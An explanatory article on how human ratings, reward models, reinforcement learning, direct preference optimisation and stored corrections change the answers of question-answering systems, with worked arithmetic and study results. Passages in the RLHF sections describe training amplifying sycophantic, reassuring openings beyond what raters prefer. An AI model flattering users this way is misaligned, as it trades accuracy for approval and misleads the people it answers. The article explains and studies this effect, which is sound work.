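# How human ratings and iterative feedback shape the behaviour of question-answering systems

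## What is a question-answering system, and where do people's ratings enter it?

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, either copied from a document or newly written. Two early systems, BASEBALL and LUNAR, looked up facts about baseball games and Moon rocks in small databases. The best known today are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with search engines that show an answer above their list of links.

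A rating is any recorded human judgement of an answer, such as a verdict of right or wrong, a score, a choice between two answers, or a thumbs up or down. The system answers questions, people rate the answers, the developers use the ratings to change the system, and the changed system answers again. This cycle is a feedback loop, and one pass through it is a round. What a rating can achieve depends on the type of system, who gave the rating, and when the developers use it.

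### Three ways to produce an answer

Suppose someone asks, "How long does it take to renew a passport?"

An extractive system takes its answer from a supplied text, such as the passport office's web page on renewals. It returns the stretch of words most likely to be the answer, such as "six weeks", and cannot return a word that the page does not contain. Much of the research on such systems developed around SQuAD, a 2016 dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a span of the paragraph. Judging an extracted answer is fairly routine, since the judge only has to compare the extracted words with the page.

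A retrieval system picks an answer from a stock of ready-made ones. For the passport question, it might return a whole paragraph from the office's list of common questions, with the six weeks in the second sentence and the fee for urgent applications in the third. *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for questions about Covid-19, with about 3,000 passages from the World Health Organization and four governments. The model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, scores how well they match, and ranks the passages. A retrieved passage can be accurate but useless, as when one person who judged the output gave the lowest mark to a passage about visas for work in critical sectors because the question concerned a different visa matter.

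A generative system writes its own answer. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and builds the answer one piece at a time. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the antitrust case over Google's search business, Mehta (2025) similarly described the model behind a chatbot as predicting an answer by drawing on its training data. For the passport question, the system might produce "Usually about six weeks, but apply earlier if you plan to travel in summer." That sentence need not appear in any document, and the advice about summer may be sound or made up.

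In practice, many systems combine these types. Many chatbots first retrieve documents and then write from them, often with links, and Google has shown machine-written "AI Overviews" on its results pages since 2024. But the more of an answer a system writes itself, the more there is for people to react to, including tone and thoroughness, which a two-word span lacks.

### Who does the judging

A rater is a person paid to judge answers. Google had about 16,000 raters in late 2023, according to its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the programme. Outside vendors employ them. Roughly 7,000 work in North America, and together the raters speak more than 80 languages. Each must pass a test on the guidelines, set personal opinions aside and judge answers on behalf of people in their region.

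Raters did not ask the questions, so they have to guess what the asker wanted. Google's overview gives the example of a person in Anaheim, California, who searches for "batman". The rater should assume the person is interested in the superhero and fail a result about the Turkish city of Batman.

Chatbot companies employ raters on a similar scale. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, then rate and critique the responses, and that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which recruits some of them, calls its contractors experts, though they may not know the subject of a particular answer they rate. Subject knowledge matters when an ordinary reader cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with a drug dose or a point of tax law.

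Users know what they wanted to find out, which a rater can only guess, but they usually don't know the right answer. The traveller who was told that a passport takes six weeks, when it really takes ten, discovers the mistake only when the passport fails to arrive, long after closing the conversation.

Researchers do not always distinguish raters from users. Li and colleagues call their data feedback from users, but it came from crowdworkers. The questions were written in advance because the workers could not have thought up enough of them, so the workers' judgements show how people judge answers to questions someone else wrote.

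### The forms a judgement takes

Suppose the system answers "six weeks" but the true figure is now ten. Feedback about this mistake can reach the developers in several forms.

| Form | What a person does | What the developers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Written model answer | Writes the answer the system should give | One good answer, but not how bad the others are |
| Verdict | Marks the answer wrong | That it fails, but not why |
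| Score | Gives it 2 out of 5 | A degree of quality, on a scale that people use differently |
| Choice between two answers | Prefers the one that reads "six to eight weeks" | Which is better, though both are wrong |
| Thumbs up or down | Presses thumbs down | That something displeased this user |
| Written correction | Types "it's ten weeks now" | What to change, if the correction is right |
| Follow-up message | Writes "are you sure? My sister waited ten" | Dissatisfaction, which someone has to infer |

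Most projects combine several kinds of feedback. Li and colleagues asked people for one of four marks, from "bad" to "excellent", and a written explanation. They collected three opinions on each pair of question and answer. Google's raters use one scale for the quality of a page and another for how well a result meets the searcher's needs. They also make simpler judgements, such as whether a query contains a spelling mistake.

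Besides ratings from a thumbs button, a system can learn from corrections and follow-up messages, which dialogue researchers were already using by 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) cites one project that asked people what a dialogue system should have said and trained it on their replies, and another that learned from preferences people showed implicitly in conversation. Implicit signals can be collected without asking users for anything, but they are ambiguous. A user who asks the same question twice may have disliked the first answer or may have lost the page.

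### Four places where a judgement enters

Training is the most direct use, because it alters the model itself. Developers can train a model to imitate written answers. Scores and choices take an extra step, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, applied to summaries of Reddit posts. By OpenAI's account of the project, about 80 contractors read pairs of summaries and picked the better one. The researchers used those choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a text, and then trained the summarising model to raise the predicted figure, the reward. The summariser wrote about a million summaries in this last stage, and the reward model scored them in the contractors' place. (The arithmetic that turns a choice into a change in the model comes in the next section.)

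A developer can also use ratings to choose among a system's candidate answers without changing the answering model. Li and colleagues used about 9,400 pieces of feedback to train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer. The original system proposed its five best passages, and the researchers added to each passage's score the predicted probability of an "excellent" rating. The passage with the highest total became the answer. The share of test questions with the correct passage on top rose from 64.75 to 66.59 per cent. Because the second model was separate, the researchers could attach it to a stronger retrieval system whose answers nobody had rated, and accuracy rose there too. The method only reorders the five passages, so it cannot help when all of them are bad.

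Some complaints call for an edit to the source material. One of the Covid-19 raters wanted better grammar and the removal of a stray "yes" at the start of an answer; another thought a passage about elderly people lacked enough detail for the question. Somebody has to rewrite the stored text in these cases, as with the outdated passport page. For a chatbot, the equivalent edits are to the documents it consults and the standing instructions that its operator places before each conversation. Search engineers use ratings in a comparable way. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (Oard, 2023) quotes Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, who testified that the company looks at queries with low rater scores to find out what it is missing.

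The last use of ratings is in deciding whether to release a new version. Google shows raters two sets of results, one with a proposed change and one without, and asks which they prefer and why. It also turns the change on for a small share of real users, usually 0.1 per cent at first, and tracks what they click and how often they give up. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 search quality tests with raters in 2023, along with 124,942 side-by-side comparisons, 16,871 live experiments and 4,781 launches. Sullivan's *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (2020) reports 383,605 tests, 62,937 comparisons, about 17,000 live experiments and about 3,600 launches for 2019. If Google counted the same way in both years, its use of raters nearly doubled, while launches rose by a third and live experiments stayed flat.

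To compare versions, Google combines the raters' scores into a measure it calls IS. One variant covers the top five results, weighted 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. Nayak testified that dropping all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point. Oard quotes an internal Google document that warns staff that the measure is only "an approximation of user utility".

A full round for the passport question might use all four. The system returns "six weeks" to a thousand people. A few press thumbs down, and raters who check the passport office's site mark the answer wrong. The developers correct the stored page, retrain the model that picks among candidate answers and perhaps the one that writes them, and ask raters to compare the new version with the old. If the raters prefer the new version, the developers release it. Its answers differ from those people rated before, so the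 old ratings describe it less well and the next round needs new ones.

### From relevance judgements to thumbs

Testing systems against human judgements is older than chatbots. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at Cranfield in England, tested indexing methods on a fixed collection of documents and questions, using human judgements of which documents were relevant to each question. The US standards institute NIST has run large evaluations of the same kind, called TREC, since 1992. In these tests, evaluators used the judgements to grade a system, and engineers decided what to do about the grade.

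Clicks made it possible to learn from users without asking them anything. Li and colleagues trace the idea to work by Thorsten Joachims in 2002, and search companies adopted it on a very large scale. The U.S. Department of Justice released notes of a call about Google's ranking that describe a component named Navboost, which measures how often users click on a given document for a given query over the most recent 13 months. But a click is weak evidence, because people click before they have read the page.

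Learning from stated preferences took its modern form in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and video-game players by asking people which of two short clips showed the better behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the method to text in 2019, and the work on summaries followed a year later. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train models to follow instructions of every kind, and that November it released ChatGPT, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside the answers. Since then, paid raters and users have both rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors in Cox's 2026 report also check that its responses are not too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter the user.

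### What search raters influence

Google has told website owners for years that raters do not decide where a page appears, and that their ratings "don't directly influence ranking" (Google, 2023). Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the instructions that raters work from, explain that people could never rate every page on the web. The same passage says that ratings help improve search engines by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results. According to Marie Haynes, a search consultant, Google added that statement in July 2022.

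The court record shows that Google uses the examples to train and tune its ranking software. Mehta found that Google's RankEmbed ranking models rely on two main sources of data, search logs and the scores of human raters. Oard, the US government's expert witness, adapted a slide by Google's expert that lists six ranking components, and Google tuned or trained all six at least partly on rating data. So the company's statement is true in a narrow sense, because a low mark for one page does not push that page down. But Google uses the marks together to train the software to recognise a good result, and the software then ranks every page, including the billions that no rater has opened. A chatbot's reward model works in much the same way, learning from people's ratings and then scoring answers that no one has rated.

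Microsoft's practice is less clear. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, mentions in passing that Bing's raters have the same indirect role as Google's. Oard told the court that Bing does not train on Google's IS ratings, and argued that comparing the two engines by that measure therefore favours Google, which had in effect been "teaching to the test".

Google's raters began by judging ranked lists of pages, and they now also judge machine-written answers called AI Overviews. The September 2025 revision of their instructions added examples of these answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

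## How does a rating change the next answer?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, then draws one answer according to those probabilities. Suppose a chatbot answers the passport question with "six weeks" 60 per cent of the time, "eight weeks" 25 per cent and "ten weeks", the true figure, 5 per cent, with other answers making up the rest. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can use ratings to adjust the parameters again, which shifts the probabilities. They can also use ratings to change what the model reads before it answers, or which of several drafts reaches the user, without changing the parameters.

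### Imitating a written answer

When a person has written a good answer, training can make the model more likely to produce it. The training program feeds in the question and then the answer, one piece at a time. At each point, it adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece the person wrote next. After thousands of examples, the model's answers come to resemble the written ones.

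In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used this method to begin training a question-answering system that searches the web. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people researching a question in a text-only browser and writing an answer from what they found. The model learned to imitate both the browsing commands and the answers. Without the demonstrations, it would have had no examples of valid commands.

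Imitation treats every demonstration as equally worth copying and cannot use bad answers. Nakano and colleagues also thought it unlikely to make a system much better than the people it copies. Developers therefore tend to use it as a first stage. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then used people's judgements of the models' answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

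### Turning a verdict into a reward

Users rate the answers a system gives, and developers have to convert each rating into a number before training can use it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* for a system that answers from a single Wikipedia paragraph. Their model first decides whether the paragraph contains an answer and, if so, which words to return. Users marked answers "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong", and the researchers used these ratings to assign each decision a reward.

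| The model's decision | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question has no answer here | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The question has an answer here | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| These words are the answer | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The researchers settled on these values in pilot studies. The −1 is large because their early models declared too many questions unanswerable.

For each parameter, the training program calculates which direction would make the decision more likely, then moves the parameter that way in proportion to the reward. A negative reward moves it the other way, and a reward of zero leaves it unchanged. Researchers call this a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule for choosing among actions, which here are answers.

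However, the verdicts come from a log of past conversations, which reflects how often the model running at the time gave each answer. For example, a simpler model with only two answers to the passport question might have given "six weeks" in 800 conversations and "ten weeks" in 200. Partway through training, it might give "six weeks" 40 per cent of the time and "ten weeks" 60 per cent, but the log would still hold four times as many verdicts on "six weeks" as on "ten weeks".

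Gao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each reward by the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, for "six weeks" and 0.6/0.2, or 3, for "ten weeks". The 800 verdicts on "six weeks" therefore count as 400 and the 200 on "ten weeks" as 600, matching how often the changed model would give each answer. As a wrong answer becomes rarer, its ratio shrinks towards zero, and so does its penalty. Without the ratio, training could keep lowering a probability that is already negligible. The ratio is capped so that a few answers that used to be rare do not dominate training. Gao and colleagues ran this procedure over nine rounds with real users.

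### From choices to a reward model

A table of rewards works when people can judge an answer right or wrong. When the answer is a page of explanation, most people find it easier to choose the better of two versions. But a choice does not give either version a numerical score, and a model in training writes far more answers than anyone could read. A reward model addresses both problems by predicting how people would rate each answer.

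The usual rule for getting from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a single number, the reward, and assumes that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

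| Reward gap in favour of A | Share of choices that go to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

To train the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, which picks the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number as a score. The model scores a pair of answers, and the developers use the two scores to compute the probability that a rater would make the choice the rater actually made. They then adjust the parameters to raise that probability. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability. The adjustment for each pair is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so training concentrates on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. That probability is 0.12 if the model scored the chosen answer 2 points higher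 than the other, and 0.88 if it scored the chosen answer 2 points lower.

Nakano and colleagues trained their reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and counted a tie as half a win for each answer. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by asking raters to rank four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model memorised them after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together. In a separate test, they trained reward models on four groups of raters and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by raters in the fifth group.

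Only the gaps between rewards matter, so adding 10 points to every answer's reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by giving the human-written demonstrations an average reward of 0. The gap between two answers also doesn't show whether raters agree. If 62 per cent of choices favour answer A, the Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 0.5, whether everyone finds A slightly better or 62 per cent of raters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B.

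### Training against the reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes the answer more or less probable according to the score. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, none of which had a human label.

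This process alone would move the model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including kinds of answers that no rater judged and that the reward model may score wrongly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model. For each answer, the penalty is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, multiplied by a constant. The penalty is zero if the answer's probability hasn't changed and large if the answer has become ten times as likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps answers varied, when a model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring one.

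The constant decides how much drift a point of reward can buy. A small constant makes drift cheap, and the model moves a long way. It is convenient to work with the inverse of the constant, the optimisation pressure, so that a higher pressure means a stronger push towards highly rewarded answers. (Papers differ on this. The letter β stands for the constant in Rafailov and colleagues' work and for the pressure in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.)

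### How far the probabilities move

A short argument shows where this training ends up if it runs to completion. Call an answer's reward minus its penalty its net reward:

net reward = reward − (1/pressure) × log(new probability / original probability)

Suppose one answer has a higher net reward than another. Training can then do better by shifting some probability from the second to the first. The shift raises the first answer's penalty and lowers the second's, so the difference shrinks, and it pays to go on shifting until the difference is gone. At the end, every answer to the question has the same net reward. (A full derivation with calculus adds one more term, but it is the same for every answer and makes no difference.) Setting the net reward equal to a constant and solving for the new probability gives

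new probability = original probability × exp(pressure × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model is the original one with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Z cancels out when the formula is used to compare two kinds of answer. After training, the odds of the first kind against the second are the original odds times exp(pressure × reward gap). Suppose a chatbot opens 30 per cent of its answers with a reassuring sentence, and 62 per cent of raters prefer answers that have one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is about 0.5. The original odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At a pressure of 2, training multiplies them by exp(1), about 2.7, to give odds of 1.16, so 54 per cent of answers then open with a reassuring sentence.

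| Pressure | Share of answers with the reassuring sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

The row for a pressure of 2 also provides a good check on the argument. An answer with the sentence has a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.29, because the share of such answers has risen from 30 to 54 per cent. An answer without it has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −0.21, which is a small bonus, because such answers have become rarer. Both have a net reward of 0.21.

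In the last two rows, the model opens with reassurance more often than raters prefer it. Thirty-eight per cent of raters prefer an answer without reassurance, yet at a pressure of 10 almost every answer includes it. The raters' split determines only the reward gap, and how far the model follows that gap depends on the pressure the developers choose. Shapira and colleagues build their account of sycophancy on this formula.

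Starting probabilities matter as much as rewards. An answer that the original model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very rare one stays rare. Suppose the original model gives the true processing time once in a million attempts. At a pressure of 4, a reward 1 point higher than every other answer's raises that to about 55 in a million. This kind of training is good at changing how often a model does things it already does, but poor at teaching it new facts.

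The formula describes an ideal case in which training can set the probability of each answer separately and continues until it brings no further gain. Shapira and colleagues say that the algorithms in use approximate this ideal when they run nearly to completion on a flexible enough model.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula can be run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

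reward = (1/pressure) × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant

The constant contains Z, which nobody can compute in practice because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the constant is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels. The prediction of which answer a rater will choose then depends only on the two answers' probabilities under the new model and the original. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, just as they would train a reward model. This method, called direct preference optimisation, does not require a separate reward model or generating new answers during training.

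In the example of the reassuring sentence, with a pressure of 2, the new model starts out identical to the original, so the implied reward gap is 0 and the implied preference is 50 per cent. Raters chose the sentence 62 per cent of the time, so on balance their comparisons raise its probability. When the sentence appears in 54 per cent of answers, the implied gap is 0.5 and the implied preference is 62 per cent, matching the raters' choices. The effects of the raters who chose the sentence and those who rejected it then cancel out. Reinforcement learning also arrives at 54 per cent.

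Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the model's implied rewards rank the rejected answer higher. This weighting was necessary in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, where the language model could degenerate without it. With the weighting, the method matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

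Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation treat answers that are missing from the data differently. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and the reward model scores all of them, accurately or not. Direct preference optimisation uses only the pairs that people compared. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove for a simplified case that training neither favours nor penalises an answer outside those pairs, so a model that handled it badly before will continue to do so. They recommend training in rounds, with new comparisons drawn from the latest model's answers.

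### Choosing among finished drafts

A reward model can also improve answers without further training. In best-of-N selection, the system writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If 30 per cent of drafts have a feature that always earns a higher score, at least one draft in a batch of four will have it 76 per cent of the time, so 76 per cent of the answers users see will have it too. Raising N favours high-scoring answers more strongly, as raising the pressure does in training. Shapira and colleagues show that selection multiplies an answer's probability by N times its reward percentile (as a fraction) raised to the power N − 1. With four drafts, an answer with median reward becomes half as common and the highest-scoring answer four times as common. No answer can become more than N times as common, so selection changes answers less than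 training at high pressure does.

Nakano and colleagues compared selection with reinforcement learning on one system. Raters preferred the best of 64 drafts to a single answer from the imitation model 68 per cent of the time. They preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning to the same baseline 58 per cent of the time, and combining the methods added little. Some of selection's advantage probably came from browsing, because the system visits many more websites in 64 attempts than in one, and the reward model can be used afterwards to identify which search turned out well. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and selection, so it may have been less reliable on answers produced by reinforcement learning. Selection requires 64 drafts for every question, whereas reinforcement learning is done only once.

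Ratings can reorder ready-made answers, as in Li and colleagues' re-ranking of Covid-19 passages. In a system that reads documents before it writes, ratings can also reorder the documents. In *Pistis-RAG*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2024) designed a ranker that learns from whether users copy an answer, ask for another or press dislike. Each reaction applies to the whole list of documents behind the answer, so the ranker has to learn from many lists which documents helped. Accuracy rose by 6 to 7 per cent on two multiple-choice exams, one English and one Chinese, though the researchers simulated the users' reactions from public datasets.

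### Storing the correction instead

When a user types "it's ten weeks now", the comment already contains the answer. The system can save the comment and show it to the model the next time somebody asks a similar question, which is faster than retraining the model.

Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues built a store of user feedback at Intel, described in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026). A language model first rewrites each comment so that it makes sense by itself. For example, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" becomes a full sentence about who is president of the United States as of 2025. The same model separates factual corrections from complaints about style, and both are stored with a cleaned-up version of the original question. When a new question comes in, the system looks for stored questions with a similar meaning. It adds their facts to the documents given to the model and their style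 advice to the model's instructions.

The researchers tested the store on 210 comments collected over a year from users of an internal technical support system who had pressed dislike. They reworded 80 of the old questions and asked them again. The system found the relevant comment for 76 of the 80, but only 61 per cent of the answers used it, according to the language model that marked them. Giving a model a correction makes the right answer more likely but does not guarantee it. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used models a and b, and that model c belonged to a different company, but the new answer still listed a, b and c. In another, a user had asked for pointers to the right entry in the company's issue tracker, but the next answer described the feature without giving any.

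The main attraction of storing corrections instead of retraining on them is speed. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures correction lag, the time between receiving a correction and being ready to answer with it. A store has almost no lag. Retraining takes much longer, and when the researchers cut it short, accuracy dropped sharply. They gave both kinds of system expert corrections, then asked differently worded questions that needed the same corrections. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the store raised the share of exactly right answers from 36.2 to 49.8 per cent, while retraining raised it from 36.4 to 41.9. The store ranks each saved correction partly by how closely the new question resembles the old one and partly by how well it fits the saved evidence. Ordinary document search, which ignores the old question,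 barely benefited from the corrections.

A system can also apply a stored correction to a question it doesn't fit. A note that passports take ten weeks, for example, is harmful if the next person is asking about an urgent renewal. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) reports tests of a 27-billion-parameter model with several memory systems. One of these systems raised accuracy from 68.0 to 85.3 per cent on a set of questions where the stored conclusion applied, but lowered it from 71.3 to 62.6 per cent on questions that resembled the stored ones but had a different answer.

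One remedy is to save each correction with the conditions under which it applies. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives the example of a database query for people aged "at least 18" that wrongly leaves out 18-year-olds. The system saves the fix together with the requirement to include the boundary value, so that a later query for people "strictly above 18" still excludes 18-year-olds. An automatic checker confirms each fix in that system. A user who types a correction into a chat window rarely says when it applies.

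Developers can instead correct the underlying documents, which removes the error for every question that draws on them. *STACKFEED* (2025) automates this by assigning each document a separate program that edits its text according to experts' feedback on the system's answers.

### What "wrong" leaves out

Most ratings, unlike typed corrections, don't supply an answer. The chatbot described earlier says "six weeks" 60 per cent of the time. Users mark that answer wrong, and training pushes it down to 20 per cent. The probabilities must still add up to 100 per cent, so the other answers gain the 40 points it lost. The ratings don't distinguish between those answers, so they grow in proportion to their original probabilities, and each one doubles. "Ten weeks" rises from 5 per cent to 10, and "eight weeks" from 25 to 50. Although the ratings were accurate, the chatbot's most common answer is now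 "eight weeks", which is also wrong. Pushing that down takes another round of ratings.

Campos, Cho and colleagues (2020) observe in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* that users can often tell whether an answer is right but cannot supply the right one. They tested how much a system could learn from such verdicts alone. They trained it on a tenth of a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia articles, then continued training on the rest in two ways. With the true answers, its score for overlap with the correct words rose from 49.0 to 55.1. With only "correct" or "incorrect", it rose to 53.1, about two-thirds of the gain. However, the researchers simulated the verdicts from the known answers and drew 50 of the system's guesses for each question. To provide the same feedback, real users would have to judge many guesses per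 question accurately.

To achieve this result, the researchers gave more weight to correct answers to which the system had assigned a low probability. A "correct" rating on such an answer provides much more information about where the right answer lies than the same rating on a high-probability answer.

Omitting the answers from saved corrections can reduce accuracy more than falsifying half of them. When Bang and colleagues left the answers blank, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 33.2 per cent, below the 36.2 per cent the system had reached before it received the experts' feedback. With half of the answers deliberately falsified, accuracy was 44.1 per cent.

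A rating also doesn't show where the mistake happened. If Gao and colleagues' system returns the wrong words, it may have been right that the paragraph held an answer but picked the wrong phrase, or there may have been no answer. Their table therefore has a 0 for that case, so the decision that an answer existed is neither rewarded nor penalised. WebGPT's problem was larger, because it could take up to 100 browsing steps before it wrote anything, and the reward model gave its score only at the end. A poor score might be due to a bad search, an unreliable source or a clumsy summary. After each complete attempt, Nakano and colleagues had the system write 15 more answers from the same sources, which roughly doubled what it learned from a given amount of data.

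### How one change spreads

All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so training on one question changes the answers to others. Developers rely on this. More than 96 per cent of the InstructGPT training data was in English, yet the models sometimes followed instructions in other languages. But these effects are hard to control. As InstructGPT was trained to produce answers its raters preferred, it got worse at several standard tests, including SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

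Kim and colleagues first trained a model on a single pair of answers. The chosen answer became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and unrelated answers hardly changed in probability. An answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. When they trained on many pairs at once, these side effects interfered with each other, and many of the answers that raters had chosen became less probable than before.

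Training on comparisons can make the chosen answer less likely, because it rewards only a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer falls from 30 per cent to 20 while the rejected one falls from 30 to 5, the gap has widened as intended, but the lost 35 percentage points have gone to answers outside the comparison. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that this probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. They trained small models to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. In one model the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The model represents words as directions, and the directions for "No" and "Never" are similar. A push towards one and away from the other cancels out what they have in common, including the refusal, and the remainder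 can point towards "Yes".

The same thing happened with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues trained Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs of answers that the model represented most similarly prevented the drop. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced InstructGPT's drops in performance on SQuAD and the other tests by mixing some of the original next-word training back in, and raters liked the resulting answers just as much.

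## How much better do answers get?

In 2023 Gao and colleagues, at Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin, collected 1,831 user ratings of their extractive question-answering system over nine rounds. The share of answers that users marked "correct" rose from 47.7 to 69.4 per cent, and the share marked "wrong" fell from 40.8 to 16.1 per cent. The researchers believed theirs was the first study to show a question-answering system improving over time through its users' feedback.

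The users were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they asked their own questions. Each picked a topic and an aspect of it, such as "Saladin" and "Death", and typed a question without seeing the Wikipedia paragraph that the system would search. When one asked what Saladin died from, the system highlighted "a fever" in the paragraph, and the user marked the answer correct. Another asked what share of Reno's population is White. The system replied that the paragraph contained no answer, although the figure of 74.2 per cent was there, and the user marked the reply wrong.

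The researchers deliberately started with a weak system, trained on only 512 example questions. They retrained it after about every 200 verdicts and gave users the new version. The whole study cost $3,330.

### Measuring the gain with F1

Because the system learns from users' ratings, those ratings are a doubtful measure of its performance, so the researchers also built a test set. They randomly selected some workers who had just typed a question and asked them to answer it themselves from the paragraph. Two more people answered each of these questions. This produced 869 test questions like those users were asking the system.

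They scored the system's answers on these questions with F1, which measures the overlap between two sets of words. Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that also appear in the reference answer. Recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the system's. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer to the passport question is "ten weeks" and the system returns "about ten weeks", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8, which researchers usually write as 80. The wrong answer "six weeks" would score 50 because one of its two words matches. F1 therefore gives some credit to bad answers, and it works best for comparing versions of one system on the same questions. If the paragraph contains no answer, the system scores 100 for abstaining and 0 for returning any words.

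Average F1 on the test set rose from 39.2 to 66.6 over the nine rounds.

### Most of the gain came from abstaining

| Test questions | F1 at the start | F1 after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With an answer in the paragraph | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| With no answer in the paragraph | 12.5 | 74.1 |
| All | 39.2 | 66.6 |

These averages imply that about 38 per cent of the test questions had no answer in the paragraph. Improvement on those questions therefore contributed about 23 of the 27 points (0.38 × 61.6), and improvement on the rest contributed about 4 (0.62 × 6.6). A system that abstained on every question would have scored about 38, almost as much as the initial system.

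Much of the change came in the first round of training, when the share of questions the system abstained on rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent and its F1 on unanswerable questions rose from 12.5 to 64.0. From the third round on, it abstained on about 38 per cent of questions, close to the right rate. Its accuracy at judging whether the paragraph held an answer also improved, from 65 to 80 per cent, though it was still wrong about one question in five.

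Abstaining helps users who would otherwise have received an irrelevant phrase. But when the paragraph did contain an answer to the user's question, the improvement was much smaller than the headline figures indicate.

### Could something else explain it?

Gao and colleagues tested whether users had learned to ask easier questions over the nine rounds, which would make any system look better. In the ninth round, they brought back their first model and randomly assigned users to either the old model or the new one, without telling them which. Users marked 47.9 per cent of the old model's answers correct, against 47.7 per cent in the first round, so the questions had not become easier for it.

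When the researchers checked 100 conversations from the first round, they found that 18 per cent of the verdicts were mistaken, but the system still learned from them. Those mistakes cannot have inflated the F1 scores, which are based on separately written answers.

Performance dipped in round 3 and again in rounds 5 to 7 before recovering. With about 200 verdicts in a round, chance alone typically moves the share marked "correct" by 3 or 4 points, so some of this movement is probably luck. Luck also affects the training. When the researchers trained ten versions of the first-round model, each on a different batch of 200 verdicts, overall F1 had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and F1 on unanswerable questions had one of 11.5. Judging such a system after a single round could therefore easily be misleading.

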